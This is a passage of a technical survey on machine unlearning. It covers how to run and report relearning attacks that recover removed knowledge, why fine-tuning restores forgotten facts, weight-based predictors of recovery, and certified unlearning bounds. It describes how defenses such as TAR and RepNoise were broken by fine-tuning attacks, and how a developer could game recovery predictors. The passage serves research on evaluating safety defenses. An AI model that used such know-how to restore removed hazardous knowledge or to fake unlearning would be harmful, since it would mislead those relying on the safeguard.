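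Choosing the best setting by its score on the test facts biases the result upward, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be lucky. Deeb and Roger reported the best of six passes at the best of six learning rates. A model that only guesses would average 25 percent on 157 four-choice questions, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If all the measurements were independent, taking the best pass in each run, averaging the two runs and then taking the best learning rate would give about 31 percent. Deeb and Roger's never-taught control scored 31.2 percent at best. Successive passes of a real run give similar scores, so the true bias is probably somewhat smaller.

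The bias disappears if the tester chooses the settings using facts other than the held-out ones. For example, the tester could train on 528 of the 628 retraining facts, use the other 100 to pick the learning rate and the number of passes, and then measure the held-out facts only once. This is also more realistic, since an attacker who lacks the answers cannot use them to choose settings. If there are too few facts to spare, the tester can instead compare the result with a control's best score from the same sweep, which has a similar bias.

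Reporting the best result from a sweep inflates measured recovery by a few points, but too narrow a search can miss much more. TAR's accuracy was near 25 percent in some of the original tests, and reruns of the same configurations reached 60 percent. A tester who has to choose between these errors should search widely and accept the small bias.

Random seeds can reverse a comparison between two methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with BECON under two attack settings. The table shows harmfulness as a percentage after the attack, so lower is better.

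| Attack setting and method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes, RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 passes, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Different learning rate, RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Different learning rate, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise wins under both settings with the first seed, but BECON wins with either of the other two. At the different learning rate, the averages are almost equal, but RepNoise's worst run is 12 points above BECON's. The worst run matters more than the average to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because an attacker can try again.

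Results also vary between runs for models without a special defense. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion weights five times on the same harmless data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The number of runs determines how likely a tester is to catch an attack that works only sometimes. If a given setting recovers the knowledge in one run out of five, a single run misses it 80 percent of the time. The chance that five runs all miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, and reducing that chance to below 5 percent takes 14 runs.

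### Why passing is not proof

Apart from sampling error, the recovery that a test finds obeys

highest recovery among attacks tried ≤ highest within the budget ≤ highest under any attack.

The test measures only the quantity on the left. A better search can narrow the gap to the middle one, but searching within one budget can't show what a larger budget would recover. A claim of removal is about the quantity on the right, so even thousands of runs that recover nothing don't prove it. Deeb and Roger accordingly describe their test as a higher bar than earlier ones, not a guarantee.

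A passed test can still support a useful claim if the claim includes the budget. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings of safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open it, but a buyer knows what the rating means. Similarly, a developer could say that a model showed no recovery in a specified sweep of up to 2,000 steps. Qi and colleagues also recommend that testers study how a defense works and design attacks specifically for it, as they did with TAR.

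### What to report

A reader can judge a recovery test only if the report gives the budget, the controls and how the tester chose the result. The table shows a minimal report on an invented test that uses dates of historical events.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model no longer holds the dates in its weights |
| Facts | 785 independent dates; 528 for retraining, 100 for choosing settings, 157 for the final test; two random splits |
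| Sweep | 6 learning rates × 2 optimizers × full or LoRA updates × quiz or plain text × 5 seeds = 240 runs per split |
| Length of runs | Up to 2,000 steps with batch size 16; measurements at 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps |
| Check on the training | The model answered at least 95 percent of the retraining questions correctly |
| Controls after the same sweep | Original model 70 percent; guessing 25 percent, since no model without the dates exists |
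| Score before retraining | 26 percent |
| Score after retraining, worst setting | 29 percent, with a margin of 5 points; full curves attached |
| General ability | 64 percent before unlearning, 63 after it, 62 after retraining |
| Conclusion | No recovery beyond guessing within this budget |

Even with this result, the retraining could have recovered as much as a fifth of what the original model knew. The upper end of the margin is 34 percent, which is 9 points above guessing, and the original model scored 45 points above guessing. A stronger attack might recover more.

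Deeb and Roger also recommend that developers release the unlearned model and the code so that others can extend the search. The developers of RepNoise and TAR had published their models, which allowed outside researchers to discover how easily both methods fail.

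## Why forgotten knowledge returns, and whether recovery can be predicted

A full sweep of recovery tests can take hundreds of training runs. If testers knew why forgotten knowledge returns, they might predict the result from the weights and skip most of those runs. The simplest explanation is that unlearning changes the weights so little that they stay close to the original ones, which give the forgotten answers. This closeness also lets rounding undo some edits. But closeness alone doesn't explain why training on other text so often restores the knowledge, because further training can move billions of weights in countless directions, most of which don't lead back to the original model.

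### How one training step moves a forgotten fact

Let L_f be the loss on a forgotten answer f, and let g_f be its gradient, the list of slopes of that loss with respect to each weight. A training step on another example x, with learning rate η, changes the weights by Δw and the loss on f as follows:

Δw = −η g_x

ΔL_f ≈ g_f · Δw = −η (g_f · g_x).

The inner product g_f · g_x multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on x lowers the loss on f, which makes the forgotten answer more probable.

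Suppose a model has three weights, g_f is (2, −1, 0) and η is 0.1. An example with gradient (1, 1, 0) has an inner product with g_f of 2 − 1 = 1, so one training step on it lowers the forgotten fact's loss by 0.1. An example with gradient (0, 0, 3) has an inner product of 0 and leaves the loss unchanged. One with gradient (−1, 0, 2) has an inner product of −2 and raises the loss by 0.2. These changes also scale with the size of g_f, which is why some methods try to flatten the forget loss around the unlearned weights.

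*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inner product to measure how much unlearning must damage retained knowledge. The inner product is symmetric, so a step of gradient ascent on f raises the loss on x by as much as a step of training on x lowers the loss on f. Training on the retained examples that unlearning harms most is therefore most likely to bring the forgotten fact back.

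The formula holds for any model, including one that never had the knowledge. In Fazel and colleagues' knowledge-graph experiments, reference models retrained without the forgotten facts still recovered some of them, because related facts shared the same weights. To explain failed unlearning, we also need to show why an unlearned model recovers more than these reference models do.

### Repairing the damage

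Unlearning usually harms some retained knowledge, and later training repairs the harm. The repair can undo the forgetting as well. A toy model with two weights shows how. Let a and b be the amounts by which the weights differ from their original values. The forgotten fact depends on both weights and the retained fact only on the first:

forgotten loss = ½(a + b)², retained loss = ½a².

Both losses are zero in the original model. If unlearning raises each weight by 1, the forgotten loss becomes 2 and the retained loss 0.5. The gradients are now (2, 2) and (1, 0), with an inner product of 2. One step on the retained fact with η = 0.1 lowers a to 0.9 and the forgotten loss to 1.805, close to the 1.8 that the formula predicts. Once the retained loss is back to zero, a is 0 and the forgotten loss is 0.5, so training on the retained fact alone has undone three quarters of the forgetting.

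The outcome depends on where unlearning placed the edit. All three edits in the table raise the forgotten loss to 2.

| Edit (a, b) | Distance from the original | Retained loss after unlearning | Forgotten loss after training on the retained fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Fazel and colleagues found this process in knowledge graphs. To forget a fact about a person, an unlearning method changes the numbers stored for that person, which also makes other true facts about them less plausible. Continued training makes those facts plausible again by moving the numbers back. In the retrained reference, facts about a person also share numbers, but there is no edit for continued training to undo.

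They also approximate how much of an edit survives. After T steps with learning rate η, the surviving share along each direction in the space of weights is roughly

σ / (λ + σ), with σ = 1/(ηT),

where λ measures how strongly that direction affects the facts in the training data. In the toy model, λ is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Ten steps with η = 0.1 give σ = 1, so the formula predicts that half of the change in a survives, while exact calculation gives 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The change in b survives completely. The approximation assumes that the gradients stay the same throughout training, which becomes less realistic the longer the training lasts.

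### Drift or reversal

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested whether fine-tuning recovers forgotten knowledge by chance or by reversing the edit. They used two-layer networks small enough that the learned knowledge could be read directly from the weights. Each network learned to detect whether an input satisfied any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". They then made each network forget one clause and fine-tuned it on the others.

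After gradient ascent, 46 percent of the networks could detect the forgotten clause again within 60 passes over data that did not contain it. After another method, which subtracts the weight changes that extra training on the clause would cause, 83 percent could. Both methods had left the pattern of weights for the clause almost unchanged. In a third method, the researchers trained a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses. None of these new networks recovered the clause, and their weights did not resemble the original pattern.

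The researchers also compared the direction of the recovery with that of the edit. Between 96 and 100 percent of the movement during fine-tuning on unrelated clauses lay along the line of the original edit. For clauses with four variables, a random direction would give about 42 percent on average, so chance drift is a poor explanation. However, the measure ignores whether the weights move forwards or backwards along the line, and any training may change the weights of a clause's variables by similar amounts because the variables are interchangeable. The return of the clause, rather than this measure, suggests that the weights moved backwards.

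### What unlearning leaves in place

Unlearning may add something that blocks an answer instead of weakening what produces it. *Erase or Hide?* multiplies each neuron's activation by the slope of a forgotten answer's probability with respect to that activation, to measure how much the neuron raises or lowers the probability. For the unlearning methods it tested, negative influences grew more than positive ones shrank, and the neurons that supported the answer were still largely active.

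If this is why knowledge returns, preventing the inhibition should reduce recovery. The paper tested this by combining gradient difference with a penalty on new negative influence. After fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B answered 13 percent of the forgotten questions, compared with 33 percent without the penalty. This supports the explanation, but RMU without the penalty did almost as well, at 14 percent.

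Measurements of activations also suggest that unlearning leaves much in place. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the main patterns of activation in every layer were nearly identical before and after a single round of unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that in image classifiers, the activations for pictures of a forgotten class still formed a tight cluster, but the last layer no longer connected that cluster with the right label.

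If so, retraining the last layer might be enough to recover the class. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, did this without any real images. They fed random vectors into the last layer, labeled the ones it classified with the least confidence as the forgotten class, and trained only that layer. Several unlearned classifiers recognized real pictures of the class again. The recovery exceeded that of a matched retrained reference for only some of the unlearning methods, so part of the recovery came from features useful for telling any classes apart.

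Their theory also uses an inner product. The first training step is guaranteed to help if the average artificial vector points sufficiently in the same direction as the average activation for real pictures of the class. The guarantee covers only that step, and recovery is still possible when the condition fails.

Facts can also leave traces after ordinary forgetting. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small language model invented facts and then trained it on others until it had partly forgotten the first ones. In the control condition, training included the same names and answers but never showed which answer belonged to which name. Relearning a forgotten fact took about 18 percent fewer updates than learning a never-seen one. A saving this small would be hard to detect by counting relearning steps for a few facts. The model also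 still slightly favored the right answers before relearning, but relearning remained faster after a statistical adjustment for this.

### A kernel account of fine-tuning

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* extends the inner-product argument from one step to a whole fine-tuning run. It collects the inner products between all the relevant gradients in a table called a kernel, and assumes their relative sizes stay roughly constant during training.

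The paper is mainly about safety training, but it also applies the theory to unlearning. Let P be the probability that a model withholds a forgotten answer. Training changes P in proportion to

P(1 − P) × (rebound + drive).

The driving force is the pull of the training data, and it is negative if the data is more closely connected with responses that reveal the answer than with responses that withhold it. The rebound force comes from the model's current behavior, because training on almost anything takes probability away from the model's most common responses. In the simplest case, with one-token replies that do not affect one another,

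rebound = −P × Σq₊² + (1 − P) × Σq₋²,

where q₊ is the probability of each reply among those that withhold the answer, and q₋ is the same for those that reveal it.

Suppose a model has learned by fine-tuning that an invented author was born in 1956, and unlearning then makes it withhold the year 95 percent of the time. If it always uses the same reply to withhold the year and always answers "1956" when it reveals it, the rebound is −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90. If it spreads its refusals evenly over four replies, Σq₊² falls to 0.25 and the rebound weakens to about −0.19. Suppression that relies on a single stock reply should therefore wear off almost five times as fast at first. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning is fragile when it mostly suppresses one repeated sentence pattern, and something similar may explain why.

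The paper's experiments fit this prediction. Language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests with a fixed template lost their safety training faster than those that had learned varied refusals, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. Another experiment trained models towards a behavior for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until their scores were close to the starting level. Models that had originally been trained for longer relearned the behavior faster, which shows that models with similar scores had retained different amounts of the original training.

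None of these experiments tested unlearning. The two forces also involve too many quantities to measure in a large model. The paper limits the theory to knowledge gained by fine-tuning, because the assumption about the kernel does not hold for pretraining. The paper also excludes methods like RMU, which act on activations. The theory may therefore help explain results on TOFU, but it doesn't cover RMU on WMDP, where both limits apply.

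### Distance as a predictor

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for signs in the weights that an unlearned model would resist relearning. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier with about 11 million weights. The 500 training images to be forgotten came from the 5,000 images of airplanes in one version of the test and from all ten classes in another.

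Siddiqui and colleagues used atypical images, which a classifier can rarely get right unless it has trained on them. Such images are like facts that a language model cannot guess. A typical photograph of an airplane looks like many others, so a classifier retrained without it still recognizes it. When the researchers chose typical images, the retrained reference already classified them perfectly, which left nothing for relearning to recover. Random selections were nearly as uninformative because most images are typical.

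On the atypical airplanes, ten passes over the retain set were enough for the jump from about 50 to nearly 100 percent described earlier. The jump occurred in classifiers unlearned with SCRUB, random labels, and circuit breakers (a method that changes activations), but not in the retrained reference. Applying TAR after other methods added no resistance. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new images instead of the retain set. This fits the repair explanation, because unlearning may have disturbed the classifier's fit to the images it had trained on.

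The classifiers that resisted relearning better had moved further from the original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance as

d = √(sum of the squared changes in all weights).

They also tested linear mode connectivity by blending the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measuring the accuracy of each blend. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier of high loss separates the two models. They found such a barrier between the original and the retrained reference, but not between the original and the classifier unlearned with SCRUB. Distance between the weights predicted recovery better than connectivity did. A method designed to create a barrier did so without moving the weights far, and it gave less protection against recovery than methods that increased the distance.

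The researchers then increased the distance on purpose, either by adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retain set, or by rewarding distance directly while training on the retain set. Both methods made the smaller classifier much more resistant, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but they also gave some of the lowest accuracies on new images. Both combine a large disturbance with a lot of training on retained data, so they partly resemble retraining from scratch, and the benefit may come from that combination more than from distance itself. With the same settings, the method that rewarded distance failed on a classifier about twice as large.

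### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues object that edits that wreck a model or do nothing useful can also score well on distance. Adding random noise to Qwen2.5-14B moved it 404 units from the original, compared with 26 for RMU, but hardly reduced its knowledge of cybersecurity.

Their results on TOFU show that a model can resist relearning without being far from the original model. With 20 authors to forget, the retrained reference was only 3.3 units from the original one-billion-weight model. A version made by selective pruning, which switches off neurons associated with the forget set, was 120 units away. After one pass over the retain and forget sets together, extraction strength rose by 0.144 in the pruned model but by only 0.010 in the reference. Mode connectivity did not distinguish fragile models from resistant ones either, since Chen and colleagues found no barrier for 42 unlearned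 models that included both kinds.

They propose that the location of the edit matters more. Training can change a weight only if the training data activates the input to that weight. An edit to weights that are active on forget-set text but silent on retain-set text should therefore survive training on the retain set, like the edit (0, 2) in the toy model. Their score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures how well an edit targets such weights. Each weight w has two importances:

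F = |w| × (activation on forget text / activation on retain text)

R = |w| × (activation on retain text / activation on forget text).

With D as the squared change in each weight,

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first is equally active on both kinds of text and the second is four times as active on forget text, so F is (1, 4) and R is (1, 0.25). An edit to the second weight alone has a FRAG of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73, and an edit to the first alone has a FRAG of −0.73. An edit that changes both equally scores 0, however large it is, which is why random noise scores low.

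Chen and colleagues compared the predictors on 30 unlearned models, leaving out those that unlearning had badly damaged. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher score always goes with less recovery and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the models made by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

The advantage may be smaller than this. The scores that Chen and colleagues list for individual models reproduce both figures for distance, but for FRAG they give only about −0.6, or about −0.3 when the models made with their own method are excluded. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference.

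FRAG mainly separates pruning from dense edits, which change many weights slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes poorly between different dense edits, which is where testers would most need it because most unlearning methods make such edits. Among gradient difference, NPO and RMU, the NPO model recovered the least in all six combinations of model size and forget set. Yet FRAG gave it the lowest or joint lowest score every time, which would mark it as the most fragile.

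The same idea leads to an unlearning method, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP). For each weight it computes

rank(F) − β × rank(R) + λ × rank(|w|),

where β sets the penalty for weights that retained knowledge needs and λ favors large weights. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3 percent of those in the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time.

In the test with 20 forgotten authors, one pass over both datasets raised extraction strength from 0.062 to 0.121 for FRP and from 0.056 to 0.701 for RMU. At almost the same distance from the original model, FRP recovered about a third as much as selective pruning, so its advantage comes from the choice of weights. However, FRP's utility fell to 0.408, compared with 0.593 for the reference model.

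Even so, FRP did not remove the knowledge. After ten passes, its extraction strength reached 0.752, compared with 0.365 for the reference, an excess recovery of 0.385. Training on the forget set activates the inputs that the retain set leaves silent, so the remaining weights can learn to compensate for the removed ones. Chen and colleagues note that their argument is weaker against an attacker who has such data.

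### Can a prediction replace the test?

FRAG takes 25 seconds to compute for the one-billion-weight model, while Chen and colleagues' shortest relearning test takes about 30 minutes. A developer comparing dozens of candidate models could use FRAG to decide which to test first, but no existing predictor can replace the test.

A rank correlation reflects the order of the models, not how much knowledge each one retains. FRP had the best scores, yet most of the forgotten answers returned after ten passes. No value of FRAG or distance indicates that knowledge has been removed. Both measures also require the original weights, which an outside tester may not have.

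The evidence comes mostly from small models and from facts learned by fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues computed their correlations only on TOFU, with models of one and three billion weights. Their result also depends on how they define importance. When they replaced activations with squared gradients on the smaller model, the correlation changed from −0.92 to +0.57, so a higher score went with more recovery instead of less. For facts from pretraining, nobody has shown that a score computed from the weights predicts the result of a sweep.

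Predictions for single facts are even weaker. Zhou cites a study in which the accessibility of knowledge inside a model predicted recovery across models but did not reliably identify which facts would return. The measure is therefore of limited use when a person asks a company to erase one fact and needs to know whether that fact will return.

A developer can also make a predictor useless by optimizing for it. Adding noise increases distance without removing any knowledge, and a developer could raise FRAG by changing weights that are active on forget-set text but have little effect on the answers. In either case, only a relearning test would show that the knowledge is still there.

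The inner product is more useful for making the test stronger. Before a sweep, a tester can compute which candidate training texts have gradients that overlap most with those of the forgotten facts, and fine-tune on those texts first. The tester must repeat this calculation during training, because the gradients change with the weights. Texts chosen this way are more likely to contain or imply the answers, so the usual checks for leakage matter even more.

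## What exact and certified unlearning guarantee about relearning

A sweep covers only the attacks the tester tried, and no score computed from the weights can replace it. A mathematical proof can cover every attack at once, provided the unlearning method was designed with the proof in mind. Such proofs compare the unlearned model with a reference model that never used the forget set, and they bound how much more any later training can recover from the unlearned model than from the reference. They do not guarantee that the forgotten facts are hard to relearn, and so far they cover only small or simple models.

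### Exact and certified unlearning

Training involves chance, so retraining twice gives two different models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts and then retrained reference models without some of those facts. The loss on a fact that neither of two retrained models had seen differed between them by at most 0.93 in nine cases out of ten, and a difference of 0.93 is a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A guarantee therefore has to compare the distribution of weights that unlearning might produce with the distribution that training without the forget set might produce.

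Exact unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining from scratch without the deleted example. Retraining from scratch does this by definition. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by planning ahead, for example by training separate models on separate parts of the data and retraining only the one whose part contained the deleted example.

Certified unlearning lets the distributions differ slightly. Let θᵤ be the weights after unlearning and θᵣ the weights of the reference. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible weights,

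Pr[θᵤ ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[θᵣ ∈ T] + δ

Pr[θᵣ ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[θᵤ ∈ T] + δ.

T can be any collection, such as all the weights with which the model answers "1948". If ε is 0.1, no collection is more than 1.11 times as likely after unlearning as in the reference, apart from δ. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes δ as the small probability with which unlikely events may break the strict bound. When ε and δ are both zero, certified unlearning is exact. The definition comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data without revealing much about any one person.

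Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the task into two steps. (They are not the teams behind NPO or the quantization tests.) The developer first computes weights close to the reference's, then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. If that difference is at most Δ, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to each weight with standard deviation

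σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. The one-weight model described earlier shows why the noise matters. Its shrunken weight was very close to the reference's 0, but its sign still revealed the year. For this model, Δ is 0.00085, so σ is about 0.004. After the developer adds noise of that size, the sign indicates the right year only 58 percent of the time.

### Why the bound survives fine-tuning and rounding

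Post-processing is anything someone does to the weights after unlearning. As Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unseen Threat*, no post-processing can weaken an (ε, δ) bound. To prove this, let g be a fixed procedure, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning followed by a quiz, with the quiz results that count as recovery chosen in advance.

Suppose first that g involves no chance. Let T be the set of all starting weights from which g leads to recovery. Recovery then happens exactly when the starting weights are in T, so

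Pr[recovery from θᵤ] = Pr[θᵤ ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[θᵣ ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[recovery from θᵣ] + δ.

If g involves chance, such as a random order of examples, the inequality holds for each possible order. Averaging over the orders doesn't change e^ε or δ, so the inequality also holds for the average.

The procedure can be rounding to 4 bits, fine-tuning on mathematics or fine-tuning on the forget set itself, as long as the reference goes through the same procedure. It can also be a whole sweep, including the tester's rule for picking each new setting. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property. Its method is for devices that jointly train a model, and the certificate still holds if they continue training on the retained data after unlearning.

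Let p be the reference's probability of recovery and q the unlearned model's. The first inequality gives q ≤ e^ε × p + δ. The second, applied to the probability of *no* recovery, gives

q ≤ 1 − (1 − p − δ)/e^ε.

The table shows both limits for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Reference's probability of recovery | Limit from the first inequality | Limit from the second inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 64% |
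| 25% | 68% | 72% |
| 60% | none (163%) | 85% |

The first inequality is useful only when the reference rarely recovers the fact. With ε = 1, it gives no limit if the reference recovers the fact more than 37 percent of the time, and the second inequality gives only a loose one. A certificate with ε = 1 therefore guarantees little for a single four-choice question, which a reference without the knowledge guesses correctly 25 percent of the time.

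The guarantee is much more informative for a large set of questions. A model that guesses on 157 four-choice questions gets 50 or more right about 3 percent of the time, so the certified model does so at most about 8 percent of the time. Guessing gets 60 or more right about twice in 10,000 attempts, so the certified model does so less than 0.1 percent of the time. These bounds hold only if the forget set covered all 157 facts and the reference model can only guess.

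### Relative removal without absolute removal

A certificate with small ε and δ shows that knowledge has been removed relative to the reference model, because no further training can recover much more from the unlearned model than from the reference. The certificate doesn't guarantee that recovery will be slow, since the unlearned model may relearn or infer a fact as quickly as the reference does.

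A certified model's weights can still contain information about the answer. Suppose an expert inspects the weights and guesses which of two equally likely years is correct. With the reference, the expert is right half the time. With a certified model at ε = 1, the second inequality allows the expert to be right up to 82 percent of the time. The limit is 50 percent only if unlearning is exact and the retained data contains no hint of the year.

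Yang and Yeung show that an absolute standard can be too strict even for a model retrained without the facts to be forgotten. They tried fixed limits that a developer could apply without such a reference. One limited the damage to retained facts. Another required that the model, after relearning the forgotten facts, behave almost like the original on other text. Only 1 of 45 retrained references passed every check. Most failures came from limits that were too strict, so failing them did not indicate hidden knowledge.

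### Facts that remain in other documents

A certificate covers a list of training examples. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, distinguish this from removing a concept such as Harry Potter, for which they claim no guarantee. If retained pages still give a deleted fact, the reference model also learns it and answers correctly with probability close to 100 percent, so the certificate sets no useful limit on the unlearned model's probability of doing so.

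Putting every copy of such a fact in the forget set can make that set large, which creates a difficulty of its own. Training with differential privacy gives a certificate for any single example in advance, but Koloskova and colleagues point out how fast it weakens for a group. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one example becomes

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)

for k examples. If ε is 0.1 for one example, it is 1 for ten examples and 10 for a hundred. At ε = 10 the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the certificate limits almost nothing.

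Methods that act only after a deletion request can avoid this, though they often have drawbacks. In Wu and colleagues' method, the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square of the number of deleted examples, so deleting ten times as many requires a hundred times as much noise. The noise in Koloskova and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the size of the forget set. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) instead adjusts the noise to the example being deleted, since many examples have little influence on the model. The paper proves its guarantee for ridge regression, a simple linear method.

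### Which reference the proof uses

Koloskova and colleagues mainly compare the unlearned model with a model that was retrained without the deleted data and then put through the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set, rather than with a plain retrained model. The procedure may have damaged this reference model. In the extreme case, a procedure that set every weight to zero would satisfy the guarantee perfectly, because it would produce the same useless model with or without the forget set.

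A tester checking such a certificate by experiment should therefore also apply the unlearning procedure to the retrained reference before comparing recovery. Otherwise the added noise could make the unlearned model relearn faster or slower than the reference for reasons unrelated to the forgotten data.

It is also unclear what retraining should mean for language models, because developers train them in stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then made each model unlearn one dataset, which contained refusals to unsafe requests. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only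 2.9 if it had learned them last.

Yu and colleagues also proved a result for linear models trained in two stages. If two models have seen the same data in opposite orders and then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, their predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one can stay close to a given retrained reference. Even if each order has its own fixed reference, at least one model must end up far from its own, because the distance between the references stays the same while the unlearned models keep separating. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone. Yu and colleagues exclude certified methods from their claim, which usually also use the retained data or place conditions on the original training.

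### When someone has the original model

The post-processing argument applies to procedures that start from the released weights alone. Even exact unlearning does not protect against someone who also has the original model, because they can prompt it for the forgotten facts or compare the two models to find out what the developer deleted. A developer who has already published the original weights therefore cannot withdraw the knowledge by publishing an unlearned version.

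Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured how clearly such a comparison reveals the deleted data. For each answer they computed

gap = average over tokens of [log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)].

On TOFU, the gap reliably separated deleted from retained answers for eight of the eleven unlearning methods they tested, none of which they certified. They see this separation as an advantage, because a company could use the gap as evidence that it had honored a deletion request. But the gap shows only that the model has become less likely to give an answer, which suppression also achieves. In the system they propose, the original model still drafts the replies and the unlearned model rejects drafts that contain deleted material, so anyone who stole a copy of the system would get all of the forgotten knowledge.

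### Deleting data after fine-tuning

Post-processing covers fine-tuning done after unlearning. But many deletion requests arrive after a developer has already fine-tuned the model, when the fine-tuned part may also depend on the data to be deleted. In *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks*, Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory of this case for topic models, which they describe as perhaps the simplest language models.

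A topic model ignores word order and treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. Training estimates the topics from how often words occur together in the same document. A developer can then adapt the model to a task, such as sorting news articles into sports and politics, by training a small set of additional weights called a head.

To unlearn documents, Wei and colleagues subtract them from the word counts and correct the topics with a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to jump close to its new minimum. Then they add noise. If the developer releases the topic model and the head separately, the topic model has to unlearn first. The developer then trains a new head on the result, and post-processing extends the guarantee to it. The number of documents that the model can unlearn without losing much accuracy is at least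 proportional to

m / (r² × √(rn)),

where m is the number of training documents, r the number of topics and n the number of words in the vocabulary. Doubling the number of topics cuts this number by a factor of almost six.

If the developer releases only the product of the topic model and the head, the number rises to about

m × q / (r × √(rn)),

where q is the probability of the rarest topic that the task needs. With 50 topics and a q of 10 percent, the improvement is fivefold, apart from constants that the theory leaves open. This version has the further advantage of not changing the underlying topic model, but for the same reason it protects nothing if anyone can obtain that model. It would not help the developer of an open-weight language model. The theory also assumes that adaptation trained only the head, whereas developers often fine-tune all of a language model's weights.

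### Certified methods for neural networks

Unlearning is harder to certify for neural networks than for linear models because a neural network's loss is not convex. It can have many separate minima, so it is hard to prove how far apart two training runs will end. The survey *SoK* (2026) still lists certified unlearning for large neural networks as a barrier to overcome.

The simplest method that needs no assumption about the loss is to scale the weights down until their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most C₀, then add noise to each weight. Koloskova and colleagues give the noise as

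σ = (C₀/ε) × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)),

which is 9.7 × C₀ with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Across d weights, the noise has a total length of about σ√d. For a network with 20,000 weights, that is about 1,400 times the length of the scaled weights themselves. For a language model with eight billion weights it is about 870,000 times, so nothing useful would survive.

Koloskova and colleagues reduce the noise by spreading it over many steps of fine-tuning on the retained data. They limit the size of each gradient, so that no step can depend too strongly on the current weights, and add a little noise at each step. The influence of the deleted data gradually fades, and ordinary fine-tuning then repairs the damage to the model's performance.

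Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, deleting a random tenth of the training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero during the first 30 noisy steps. The model then took 23 passes over the data to reach 50 percent accuracy, while retraining from scratch took 30. In another experiment, they certified only three new layers on top of a larger network trained on public images. On a task with 100 classes, this model reached 60 percent accuracy after 32 passes, while retraining took 34. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to apply as the number of weights grows.

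Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran the same method on a small image transformer in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. The transformer's accuracy dropped from 88 percent to below 20 percent and did not recover in 300 steps of further fine-tuning.

They explain that the method saves so little time because its guarantee holds for any starting weights. A network with random weights must therefore end up almost indistinguishable from one that started fully trained. If the method reliably produces a good model in a given number of steps, it must also be able to train one from scratch in that many steps. So a method with this guarantee can hardly be both accurate and much faster than retraining.

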